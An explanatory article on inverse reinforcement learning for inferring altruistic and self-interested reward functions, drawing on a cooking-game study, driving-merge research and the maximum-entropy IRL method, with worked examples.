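# Inferring Reward Functions from Altruistic and Self-Interested Behaviour

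## Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. These methods express the goals as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and assume that the agent is trying to make the total as large as it can. Researchers have used IRL to study animal behaviour and to teach machines tasks from demonstrations. A smaller body of work applies it to altruism, trying to infer how much people or programs care about one another.

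*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied IRL to the behaviour of 300 people playing a cooking video game. Each person played a cook who had a pot a few steps away and earned points for every soup they delivered. A second cook, on the other side of a counter, had to walk much further for each onion. After picking up an onion, the player could put it in their own pot or leave it on the counter for the second cook, which took time they could have spent on another soup. Passing the onion looks like concern for the other cook, but measuring that concern takes several steps, and most of them rest on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the act alone.

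### Rewards, policies and the softmax rule

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and a program learns how to behave. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lays out the standard setting, a Markov decision process, in full. At each step the agent is in some state. If the agent is a cook, the state might include where the cook stands, what the cook is holding, and how many onions are in the pot. The agent takes an action, such as a step to the left, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in every state, including states that never came up, so it describes the agent's behaviour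 completely.

The agent compares rewards that arrive at different times using a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and the agent's return is the sum of these discounted rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The value of an action in a state, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards.

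Suppose, for illustration, that a delivered soup earns 10 points, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and nothing after the next soup counts. If the cook uses the onion, the soup is delivered in 10 steps and is worth $10 \times 0.95^{10}$, about 5.99. If the cook passes the onion and fetches another, the soup is delivered in 16 steps and is worth about 4.40. A cook who cares only about points and never errs will always use the onion.

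People do err, though, and they work with limited information and limited patience for calculation. Many IRL methods therefore assume a noisy chooser, and a common version is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

Here $\beta$ is the choice precision. When $\beta = 0$, the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. With two options, the log odds of passing equal the value of passing minus the value of keeping, multiplied by $\beta$. For the points-only cook that difference is −1.59, so the cook passes about 17% of onions at $\beta = 1$ and fewer than 1% at $\beta = 3$. If the reward function also adds 2 points the moment the cook gives an onion away, passing is worth 6.40, and at $\beta = 1$ the cook passes 60% of the time.

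### Running the calculation in reverse

An observer of the kitchen has the opposite problem, with a record of the passes and the soups but not the reward function. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) first formally stated this problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They meant it for teaching a machine a skill by showing it an expert, and for finding out what a natural system is optimising. Course slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples of the second use.

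Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which there are finitely many states and the observer knows the whole policy. They then allowed for infinitely many states by making the reward a linear function of features of the state. Finally, they assumed that the observer has only a finite set of traces, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. In every case, a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal, so they used a heuristic to choose one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

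Economists and psychologists have long inferred preferences from choices, under the name of revealed preference. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) distinguishes work on eliciting preferences, which typically deals with one-step choices, from IRL, which deals with sequences of them. Sequences matter in the onion example because passing the onion delays a later soup, and an observer can only estimate how much that delay matters to the cook with a model of everything that happens in between.

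Besides that model of the environment, the observer needs a behavioural model, a rule such as softmax that connects rewards to choices. Different rules can lead the observer to infer different rewards from the same behaviour. In the invented kitchen, suppose the observer sees the cook pass 60% of onions, knows the timings, and wants to know how many extra points the act of passing must be worth to the cook. Softmax gives about 2.0 with $\beta = 1$ and about 1.8 with $\beta = 2$. An observer who assumes perfect optimality can explain a mixture of passing and keeping only as indifference between the two, and so infers 1.6.

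### Why copying the cook is not enough

Behaviour cloning is an easier way to get a program that behaves like the cook. It trains the program to output whatever the demonstrator (the person or program whose behaviour serves as data) did in each state, without using a reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual argument for inferring the reward function instead: even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a copied policy unusable, while the reward function still applies and a learner can work out a new policy from it. For example, if the onion store is moved to the far wall, a cloned cook may well walk to where the onions used to be.

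In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. That is good enough for someone who wants a working robot. Skalse and Abate rightly argue that a wrong reward is acceptable for imitation if it helps the imitator, but not for understanding the demonstrator's preferences. Claims about altruism are claims about preferences, so skilful imitation only weakly supports them.

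Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared cloned partners with partners built from inferred rewards in their own simulated kitchen. Their chefs ranged from indifferent to mildly spiteful, and the task was to build each of two chefs a partner with any chosen level of altruism, from hostile to generous. They measured error by comparing the chef's performance with that partner to its performance with one that knew the true rewards, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. The error was 0.548 for a cloned partner and 0.025 for a partner built from rewards inferred by their best method.

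The comparison is a little unfair to cloning, since a clone has no altruism setting to adjust. MAMQL, a rival IRL method, is a more useful comparison. It had data on the chefs in only one pairing, its inferred rewards were poor, and its partner's error was 0.450, not far from the clone's. A reward function is therefore an advantage only if it is roughly correct.

### Two meanings of altruism

"Altruism" can describe an act or a motive. In evolutionary biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when it increases others' expected number of offspring and reduces its own. It does not need to intend this consciously. The same encyclopedia's *Altruism* concentrates on the motive, a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake.

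Concern for others and personal sacrifice can each occur without the other. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket rings the box office so that somebody else can have it. The encyclopedia counts this as pure altruism, though he gives up nothing he could have used. A cook might make a sacrifice by passing an onion without concern for the neighbour, either because the neighbour's call for help looked like an instruction from the game or in the hope of a favour later. Motives can also mix. In the encyclopedia's example, a driver slows down near children both for their sake and to avoid prosecution, and her speed alone would not show how much each motive contributed.

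Some motives are moral without being altruistic in this sense, such as wanting to keep a promise to return a borrowed book. The layout of the onion game is deliberately unfair to one cook, so a player who wants to even things up may be thinking about fairness and hardly at all about the neighbour's welfare.

Oliveira and colleagues define altruism as behaviour that benefits others even if it leaves the actor worse off, and they did not ask players about their beliefs or intentions. Villin and Dimitrakakis write altruism into the reward function as a weight $\lambda$ on other agents' rewards, which is zero for pure self-interest and negative for spite. This weight is closer to a motive, but an observer still has to fit it to behaviour. If an agent helps only to receive help later, and the observer's model leaves out the later help, the observer can still fit a positive $\lambda$. The fit can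 therefore establish only that the agent acts as if it gave weight to the other's gains.

### Whose behaviour goes in

A demonstrator in this literature may be a script, a simulated agent with a reward function, or a person, and the meaning of the learned reward depends on which one it is.

Scripts are the simplest case. In one round of the onion game, the human player takes the badly placed side of the kitchen. Oliveira and colleagues paired half the players with a program that leaves onions on the counter and the other half with a program that never does. These programs follow instructions and need not have a reward function. An IRL algorithm given their traces would still return one, because some reward function fits any behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. A learned reward that favours sharing would therefore summarise the script, but it would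 not show that the script has a goal.

With simulated agents, the experimenter chooses the reward function first and computes the behaviour from it. For one set of tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis generated random games with three players and 512 states. They drew each agent's altruism weight at random between −5 and 5 and assigned a reward of 1 to a random selection of state-action pairs and 0 to the rest. They then computed how agents with those rewards would play against one another and gave the inference methods only the resulting behaviour.

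Human traces can be sorted before training or left unsorted. Oliveira and colleagues cut the first round of play into 2,958 short traces, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. They labelled each trace by where the onion ended up, and 476 of them, or 16%, ended on the shared counter. They used those 476 to train a "fully altruistic" agent and the rest to train a "non-altruistic" one. (A sentence in an earlier version, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), attributes the two sets of behaviour to an "altruistic bot" and a "non-altruistic bot", but both versions describe building the sets from labelled human traces.) The demonstrator who passes every onion is therefore a composite of passes made by many players. The reward favours passing because the traces were sorted that way, so the two agents are useful as reference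 points but uninformative about anyone's values.

To compare groups, the same study pooled traces by whether players identified as Latino or White and left passes and keeps in their natural proportions, which preserves how often each group shared. Pooling also treats each group as a single demonstrator with a single policy, so a group in which one player in six always passes can look the same as a group in which everybody passes one onion in six. The purely self-interested cook with the invented numbers also shares at a rate of one in six, by error alone. The match is a coincidence and is not evidence about these players, but it is a reason not to read a rate of sharing directly as an amount of concern.

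Researchers can check an inferred reward against the true one only when the agent is simulated and its reward is known. With human data, they can test whether a learned reward reproduces the behaviour, as Oliveira and colleagues did by measuring the distance between the players' traces and those of the trained program. A close match does not show which reward function is correct, because different functions can produce the same policy. Villin and Dimitrakakis knew the true altruism weights in the random games, so they could measure how far each method's estimates were from them. An existing method, MAAIRL, had an error of 3.3, more than three times that of random guessing, while their own best method had an error of 0.024.

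These simulated tests are limited because their agents choose by a softmax rule, which is roughly how the inference methods expect agents to choose. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. A bad result in simulation therefore counts heavily against a method, but a good one doesn't show that people choose the way the simulated agents did.

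To infer players' values from what they do with onions in the game, a researcher records their actions, decides which features of the situation the reward may depend on, assumes a rule for how players choose actions, and fits a reward function. Many functions fit the same behaviour, so the researcher needs a further rule for selecting one. The researcher then repeats the process for a second group, puts the two results on a common scale and finds a difference. The last step is to claim that this difference reflects how much each group cares about others, rather than how well the players understood the game, how carefully they played, or what they thought the counter was for.

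## Ways to write concern for others into a reward function

The cook's 2-point bonus rewarded the act of giving an onion away, so the cook would have got it even if the neighbour had dropped the onion on the floor. Economists and psychologists usually write concern for others as a term that depends on what the other person ends up with, and they have several formulas for it. Two formulas can predict the same choice in one situation and different choices in another, so the formula an observer picks partly determines what the data can show.

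### A weight on the other's reward

The simplest form adds the other person's reward to one's own, multiplied by the altruism weight $\lambda$:

$$R_{\text{self}} = r_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{other}}$$

Each $r$ is an intrinsic reward, the part of the reward that concerns a person's own goals. The idea goes back to the altruism scale that the psychologist Jack Sawyer proposed in 1966. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe someone at 1 on this scale as valuing both people's welfare equally, and someone at −1 as valuing harm to the other as much as their own gain. For larger groups, they apply $\lambda$ to the average of the others' intrinsic rewards.

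The formula uses the other person's intrinsic reward to avoid circularity. If two people instead cared about each other's whole reward, including the other's concern for them, substituting one formula into the other would give $R_1 = (r_1 + \lambda_1 r_2)/(1 - \lambda_1\lambda_2)$. As long as the product of the weights is below 1, both people rank outcomes as they would with intrinsic rewards. If both weights equal 1, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

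The size of $\lambda$ also depends on units. A weight of 0.5 is easy to interpret when both rewards are in dollars. But if a researcher counts the cook's reward in points and the neighbour's in soups, with each soup worth 10 points, the same preference has a $\lambda$ of 5.

### The same weight as an angle

Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how people divide rewards between themselves and others. *RACE-SM* (2024), a study of automated merging, credits Griesinger with the ring model behind it. The ring puts one's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, and a person's orientation is the angle of a line from the centre, starting from the own-payoff axis. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use the angle $\phi$ as follows:

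$$R_{\text{self}} = \cos(\phi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\phi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

A person at 0° cares only about their own reward, and a person at 90° cares only about the other person's. A person at 45° maximises the sum of the two rewards, and a person at −45° maximises their own reward minus the other's.

Dividing by $\cos\phi$ recovers the first formula, with $\lambda = \tan\phi$, for any angle between −90° and 90°. The angle can also describe people whom no finite $\lambda$ fits, namely the pure altruist at 90° and anyone beyond 90°, who gives negative weight to their own reward. When choices are noisy, the choice precision must also be converted, because $\cos\phi$ shrinks the whole reward. Under the softmax rule, an angle of 45° with a precision of 1 produces the same behaviour as $\lambda = 1$ with a precision of 0.71. Researchers who hold the precision fixed can therefore get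 different answers from the two forms.

Psychologists estimate the angle from choices between stated payoffs. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* describes a 24-scenario version that sorts people into altruistic, cooperative, individualistic and competitive orientations. In the laboratory studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic.

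### Disliking inequality

Some people may share because they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a formula for this, which for two people with payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$U_i = x_i - a\,\max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - b\,\max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

The number $a$ measures how much person $i$ dislikes being behind, and $b$ how much they dislike being ahead. (Fehr and Schmidt write $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ already stands for choice precision.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that $b$ lies between 0 and 1 and that $a$ is at least as large as $b$, since people mind being behind more. Someone who is ahead with $b = 0.5$ is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At $b = 1$ they would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper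 limit on $a$. A person who is behind with $a = 4$ would pay a dollar to cost the other person \$1.25.

*Distribution*, a page of notes on behavioural economics, rearranges the formula into weights on the two payoffs. A person who is ahead puts weight $b$ on the other's payoff and $1-b$ on their own, and a person who is behind puts $-a$ on the other's and $1+a$ on their own. The altruism weight $\lambda$ is then $b/(1-b)$ when ahead and $-a/(1+a)$ when behind. With $b = 0.4$ and $a = 0.6$, the same person has a $\lambda$ of 0.67 when ahead and −0.38 when behind. An observer who fits a single $\lambda$ to both situations will get a value in between, possibly near zero, and may conclude that this person is almost indifferent to other people's payoffs.

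Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), let the two weights vary freely:

$$U_i = \begin{cases}(1-\rho)\,x_i + \rho\,x_j & \text{if } x_i > x_j\\ (1-\sigma)\,x_i + \sigma\,x_j & \text{if } x_i < x_j\end{cases}$$

Inequity aversion corresponds to a positive $\rho$ and a negative $\sigma$. If both are positive and $\rho$ is larger, the person wants everyone to do well and gives extra weight to whoever has less. Charness and Rabin's experiments favoured this second pattern, because their subjects cared more about raising payoffs, especially low ones, than about reducing differences. The subjects also stopped making sacrifices for people who were unwilling to make sacrifices themselves, so the full model lowers the weight on someone who has behaved badly. A weight estimated in one encounter may therefore be a poor predictor of the weight in the next.

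In games that unfold over time, an observer using inequity aversion also has to choose whether to apply the formula at each step or to the final totals, because the two can give different utilities. With a constant $\lambda$ and no discounting, both give the same result. Suppose one person gets 10 points while the other gets nothing, and then they swap. Under inequity aversion with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.45$, the first person's utility is 5.5 in the first step and −6 in the second, a total of −0.5. Applying the formula to the final totals of 10 each gives 10. Using totals is probably closer to how people think about taking turns, but then the state has to include a running score for each player.

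### Two choices that separate the forms

A person can either take 10 and leave the other person with nothing, or accept 6 so that the other also gets 6. If they choose (6, 6), they give up 4 so that the other gains 6, and this choice sets a lower limit on each formula's parameter. The first formula requires $6 + 6\lambda > 10$, so $\lambda$ is above 2/3. The corresponding angle is above 33.7°, whose tangent is 2/3. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, (10, 0) is worth $10 - 10b$, which is below 6 only if $b$ is above 0.4. Charness and Rabin's $\rho$ has the same limit.

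This choice doesn't show whether the person wanted the other to have more or wanted them both to have the same amount. A second choice, between (6, 6) and (6, 10), distinguishes these motives. The chooser gets 6 either way, so only their attitude to the other's extra 4 matters.

| Form of concern | Prefers (6, 6) to (10, 0) if | Then, offered (6, 6) or (6, 10), prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward plus $\lambda$ times the other's | $\lambda > 2/3$ | (6, 10) |
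| Angle $\phi$, up to 90° | $\phi > 33.7°$ | (6, 10) |
| Inequity aversion | $b > 0.4$ | (6, 6) |
| Separate weights $\rho$ and $\sigma$ | $\rho > 0.4$ | (6, 10) if $\sigma > 0$, (6, 6) if $\sigma < 0$ |

The observer needs both choices to rule out competitiveness. A competitive person also prefers (6, 6) to (6, 10), to stop the other person from getting ahead, but would have taken (10, 0).

Real people choose noisily, and the noise affects the first choice more than the second. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and a choice precision of 1, the altruist picks (6, 6) over (10, 0) only 55% of the time, because the two options are worth 10.2 and 10. The altruist picks (6, 10) over (6, 6) 94% of the time. Someone with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.45$ picks (6, 6) at a similar rate to the altruist in the first choice, 62%, but picks (6, 6) 92% of the time in the second.

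The second choice doesn't affect the person's own payoff, so it shows the sign of their concern when they have less than the other person, but sets no lower limit on its size. To find a lower limit, the observer has to offer a choice where helping the other person reduces the chooser's own payoff. Someone who prefers (5, 10) to (6, 6) gives up 1 so that the other person gains 4, so their $\lambda$ is above 1/4.

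Most choices in the onion game are like the first one. A player on the good side of the kitchen is normally ahead of the neighbour, so an altruist and an inequity-averse player would both pass onions. Telling them apart would require a kitchen in which the player could help a neighbour who was already ahead.

### Rewards built from features of the game

A researcher can also define the reward function by assigning numbers to features of the game, such as a soup delivered or an onion on the shared counter, without including the other person's reward. IRL then finds the numbers that fit the behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues took this approach in the kitchen game. Because their reward function had no parameter for altruism, they had to assess it afterwards by comparing how much reward the fitted function gave to sharing and to cooking.

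The advantage of this approach is that the researcher doesn't need to know what the neighbour wants or assume that concern takes a particular form. The disadvantage is that the fitted numbers are ambiguous. Suppose the fit gives 2 points to an onion on the counter, and the onion brings the neighbour 5 points' worth of soup. The player behaves like someone who weights the neighbour's reward by $\lambda = 0.4$. The two differ when the neighbour's pot is full and another onion is useless, because the player with $\lambda = 0.4$ stops passing onions while the player who gets 2 points per onion continues. If the pot was never full in the recorded games, the two reward functions fit the data equally well.

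### Estimating the angle from driving

A driver who slows down to let someone merge gives up a little time for a stranger, so traffic is a good place to look for altruism outside the laboratory. Schwarting and colleagues began this line of work with 92 merges from NGSIM, a US government dataset of vehicle movements on Highway 101. They first used IRL to learn drivers' own rewards. Then, for a range of candidate angles, they predicted how the cars would move if each driver chose the best response to the other. They judged an angle more likely the closer its predicted path came to the real one, and they updated the estimate as the merge went on.

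They scored predictions by squared position error, relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles. Letting the drivers respond to one another, with every angle at zero, cut the error from 1.0 to 0.947. Using the best constant angle for each interaction reduced it to 0.821, and letting the angle change during the merge reduced it to 0.753. The angle clearly helps prediction, but it also adds an adjustable number for each driver, and the comparison includes no rival model in which another trait, such as impatience, varies instead.

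In a simulated merge, the researchers knew the true angle was 80°. The estimate settled on this value while the two cars had to react to each other, but it was unreliable before and after, because a driver who isn't reacting to anyone gives no evidence of how much they care about others.

Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the others (P < 0.002). This difference need not reflect personality, because a merging driver is running out of lane, and the same person may push in at one junction and make room at the next. In one merge, the driver on the main road looked egoistic at 2 seconds, more prosocial at 5 seconds while dropping back, and egoistic again once the other car was in. Psychologists use "social value orientation" to mean a stable trait, but an estimate that changes this quickly seems to describe the manoeuvre more than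 the driver.

One remedy is to let drivers differ in their own goals as well. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives each driver weights on personal goals and a separate social value orientation. The model can then represent a driver in a hurry differently from one who doesn't care about others, though the observer has to infer both the weights and the orientation from the same few seconds of movement.

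Studies also differ in which terms the angle weights. *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Le and Malikopoulos, 2022) simulates merging traffic. The cosine multiplies a driver's own penalties for accelerating and for departing from top speed, and the sine multiplies a penalty for coming close to a collision, which both drivers want to avoid. At 90°, which Le and Malikopoulos call purely altruistic, a driver minimises only this shared penalty, so someone who cares only about their own safety could score high on altruism.

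*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) uses the angle as one input to a neural network that predicts where nearby cars will go. The system observes 3 seconds of driving and forecasts the next 5. It estimates the angle with a Bayesian form of IRL, which keeps a probability for each possible angle and revises it as data arrive. On NGSIM the average error was 0.28 metres, against 0.35 for the best rival system. Fixing every driver's angle at 45° raised the error only to 0.31 metres, while fixing it at 0° gave 0.33 and at 90° gave 0.36. Removing the planned path of the system's own car raised the error by about as much, so individual differences in orientation account for a modest part of the system's accuracy.

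A worked example from Zhou and colleagues gives more reason for caution. One car merges in front of another moving at only about 7 metres per second. The estimated angles for both cars start near 0°. The slow car's estimate climbs to about 135° within seconds, then falls to about 22° after the merge. Zhou and colleagues interpret the peak as strong altruism, but by their own formula a driver at 135° puts a negative weight on their own reward, as if they wanted a worse journey. The merging car's estimate also moves towards 135° after the lane change, while that car is accelerating away. The slow car may have been making room or may have been stuck in traffic. Such estimates can improve forecasts even when they are not believable as descriptions of a driver's attitude to other people.

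### Competing in order to coordinate

Drivers also use their movements to communicate. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists accelerating, braking and turning among the cues drivers use to negotiate. A driver may speed up to signal their intentions to another driver, but a formula with one social parameter has no term for that motive.

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, found behaviour of this kind at a junction in Shanghai. They filmed the evening rush hour and extracted 613 encounters between a car turning left and an oncoming car going straight. Avoiding a crash benefits both drivers, so they used a group reward for keeping the two cars apart in space and time, instead of a separate reward for the other driver. Their angle weighs this group reward against the driver's individual reward for progress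 along their own path. A negative angle means the driver acts as if being close to the other car were desirable, which they label competitive.

Left-turning drivers who gave way had a mean angle of 0.19 radians, or about 11°. Those who went first fell into a cooperative cluster, with a mean of 0.27, and a competitive cluster, with a mean of −0.34. The competitive drivers were not obviously reckless. They started with a larger predicted gap than the cooperative drivers, 3.5 seconds against 2.8, although the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.07). The two clusters' actual gaps when clearing the junction did not differ significantly.

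Zhao and colleagues simulated competitive and cooperative versions of the turn to find out what competitive driving achieved. With a starting gap of 2.5 seconds, the competitive turn ended in a collision and the cooperative one did not. With 3.5 seconds, both turns were safe, but the competitive driver left a smaller gap and made about the same progress as the cooperative one. Human drivers turned competitively in exactly the conditions where doing so had no benefit in the simulation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these drivers were signalling that they would not yield, so that the oncoming driver could plan around them.

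One of the filmed encounters fits this explanation well. The oncoming car could have gone first but kept slowing down. The turning car accelerated, and its estimated angle went negative. An observer with only that angle would have judged the driver selfish or worse. Once the turning car had a safe lead, it eased off, its angle turned positive, and the two cars passed the same point about 3 seconds apart. The turning driver seems to have accepted the other driver's offer to go first, and hesitating would have delayed both cars.

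This explanation is an inference, since nobody asked the drivers what they meant. In the simulation, competitive turns earn nothing under Zhao and colleagues' reward function, which counts progress, lane-keeping and distance from the other car, but not how clear a driver's intentions are to the other driver. If it also rewarded clarity, the same burst of acceleration could be compatible with a positive weight on the other driver's safety.

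## How maximum-entropy inference turns traces into rewards

After choosing what the reward function can depend on, a researcher has to fit it to the recorded behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's method looks for a policy whose average feature counts, such as soups delivered and onions left on the counter, match the demonstrator's. Many policies can match the same counts, however. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a principle for choosing among them, and *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) extended it to neural networks. Oliveira and colleagues used the neural-network version for the onion game. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the approach to payment fraud.

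### Why the probabilities are exponential

In the original version, the reward of a trace $\tau$ is a weighted sum of its feature counts, $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$. If a trace contains one soup and two onions on the counter, its reward is the weight on soups plus twice the weight on counter onions. The probability of a trace rises exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}$$

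Here $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible traces, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Traces with equal rewards are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a trace about 2.72 times as probable.

The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy, $-\sum P \log P$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions over traces that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts, Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some traces for reasons that the counts don't support. To find it, they maximise entropy with a Lagrange multiplier $\theta_k$ for each feature count and another, $\mu$, for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each trace to zero gives

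$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \mu = 0,$$

which rearranges to the exponential formula. The reward weights are therefore the multipliers that make the counts match. Reading the weights as someone's preferences takes a further assumption about how that person chooses.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make one such assumption, that departures from the best action are random mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an older economic model gives nearly the same mathematics under a different assumption. In that model, people always take the action that is best for them, but the observer cannot see all of their reasons. An occasional pass could therefore be a mistake or a deliberate response to the neighbour's call for help, which the kitchen study's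 reward function does not take as an input, and the fit would be the same either way.

The trace model also differs from the softmax rule given earlier, which compares actions one at a time by $Q^*$. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally rewarding routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch. The trace model gives each route a probability of one third, while the softmax rule gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others.

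### Observed visits minus expected visits

To fit the weights, the algorithm maximises the average log-probability of the $m$ recorded traces:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta \cdot f(\tau_i) - \log Z(\theta)$$

The derivative of the first term is the demonstrator's average feature count, $\tilde f$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is

$$\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\tau f(\tau)\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau)) = \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau),$$

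which is the average count that the current reward predicts. The gradient is the difference between the two:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau)$$

If there is one feature per state, recording how often a trace visits it, the gradient is the observed number of visits minus the expected number. When the recorded players stand at the counter more often than the current reward predicts, the reward for standing there goes up. The algorithm repeats five steps:

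1. Start from a guessed reward, such as zero everywhere.
2. Solve for the policy. Working backwards from the ends of the traces, add up the exponentiated rewards of every way of continuing. The probability of an action is its share of the total for that state.
3. Run the policy forwards from the starting state to get the expected visits to each state.
4. Subtract the expected visits from the demonstrator's visits.
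5. Move the weights a small step in the direction of the difference, and return to step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

The backward and forward passes avoid listing every trace, which would be impractical because the number of traces grows exponentially with their length. When each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and the reward is linear, every local maximum of $L$ is a global maximum, so the starting guess doesn't affect how well the final reward fits.

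Ziebart and colleagues handled chance events with an approximation that, as Gleave and Toyer explain, makes the modelled agent seek risk. Suppose an action leads to 4 units of future reward or to none, with equal probability. The average is 2, but the approximation gives the action a value of about 3.3, the log of the average of $e^4$ and $e^0$. If a neighbour collects onions unpredictably, the approximation can therefore overstate the value of passing one, and the fitted reward for passing will then be too low. A 2010 revision by Ziebart and others, maximum causal entropy, removes the problem by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

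Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route with 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and learned a single set of weights for all the drivers. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the method's most probable route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of its distance. The overlap was 77.3% with the action-by-action softmax rule and 72.4% with the assumption that drivers take the fastest route. Most of the accuracy therefore came from assuming that taxi drivers want to arrive quickly, and the learned preferences added 6.4 percentage points.

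### Fitting one number to the onion traces

The full calculation for the onion game involves thousands of states, but a two-option version shows how it works. This version ignores the route and treats each trace as a choice between sharing and cooking soup for oneself. In the kitchen study, 476 of the 2,958 traces (16.1%) ended in sharing. If $d$ is the reward for sharing minus the reward for cooking, the model predicts that a player shares with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

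With equal rewards, $d$ is 0 and the model predicts 50% sharing. The first gradient for sharing is $0.161 - 0.5 = -0.339$, so the reward for sharing falls. With a step size of 1, $d$ becomes −0.34 and the predicted rate drops to 41.6%. The next gradient is smaller, −0.255, and takes $d$ to −0.59. After ten updates $d$ is −1.40 and the predicted rate is 19.8%. The fit settles where the prediction equals 16.1%:

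$$d = \log\frac{476}{2{,}482} = -1.65$$

The model fixes the choice precision at 1, so the estimate that sharing is worth 1.65 less than cooking is in units set by the noise in people's choices. At a precision of 2, the same data would give −0.83. The figure is also a total for the whole trace, so a player who values the act of sharing at 2 and the lost time at −3.65 has the same $d$ as one who values sharing at 0 and the lost time at −1.65.

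The inferred reward difference also depends on how many routes the observer lists as possible, even if nothing about the players changes. If the kitchen had two equally good routes to the pot and one to the counter, the trace model would predict one-third sharing at equal rewards, and a difference of only −0.96 would bring that prediction to 16.1%.

Short lists of options also make the computation practical. A car has too many possible movements to sum over, so Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated a limited set of paths that each driver could have taken and summed over those. Their fitted weights therefore depend partly on which paths they generated.

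### Replacing the weights with a neural network

A weighted sum cannot express a preference such as "pass the onion only if my own pot is full" unless the researcher supplies a feature for that combination. Wulfmeier and colleagues let a neural network compute the reward from the features instead. If $g$ is the network's output and $\mu$ stands for visits to each state, the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

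$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = (\mu_{\text{observed}} - \mu_{\text{expected}}) \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the same difference in visits as before. The second is how each weight in the network affects the reward, which standard backpropagation computes. With a single linear layer, the method reduces to the original one.

Wulfmeier and colleagues demonstrated the network's advantage on a grid of red and blue cells. The true reward was positive where exactly four of the nine cells in a neighbourhood were blue, negative where exactly five were, and zero elsewhere, so a single cell's colour gave little information about the reward. The network recovered this pattern well even though 30% of the demonstrated actions were random, while the linear version could not represent it. On an easier grid, the network needed more demonstrations than a rival method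 to reach the same accuracy, as flexible models usually do.

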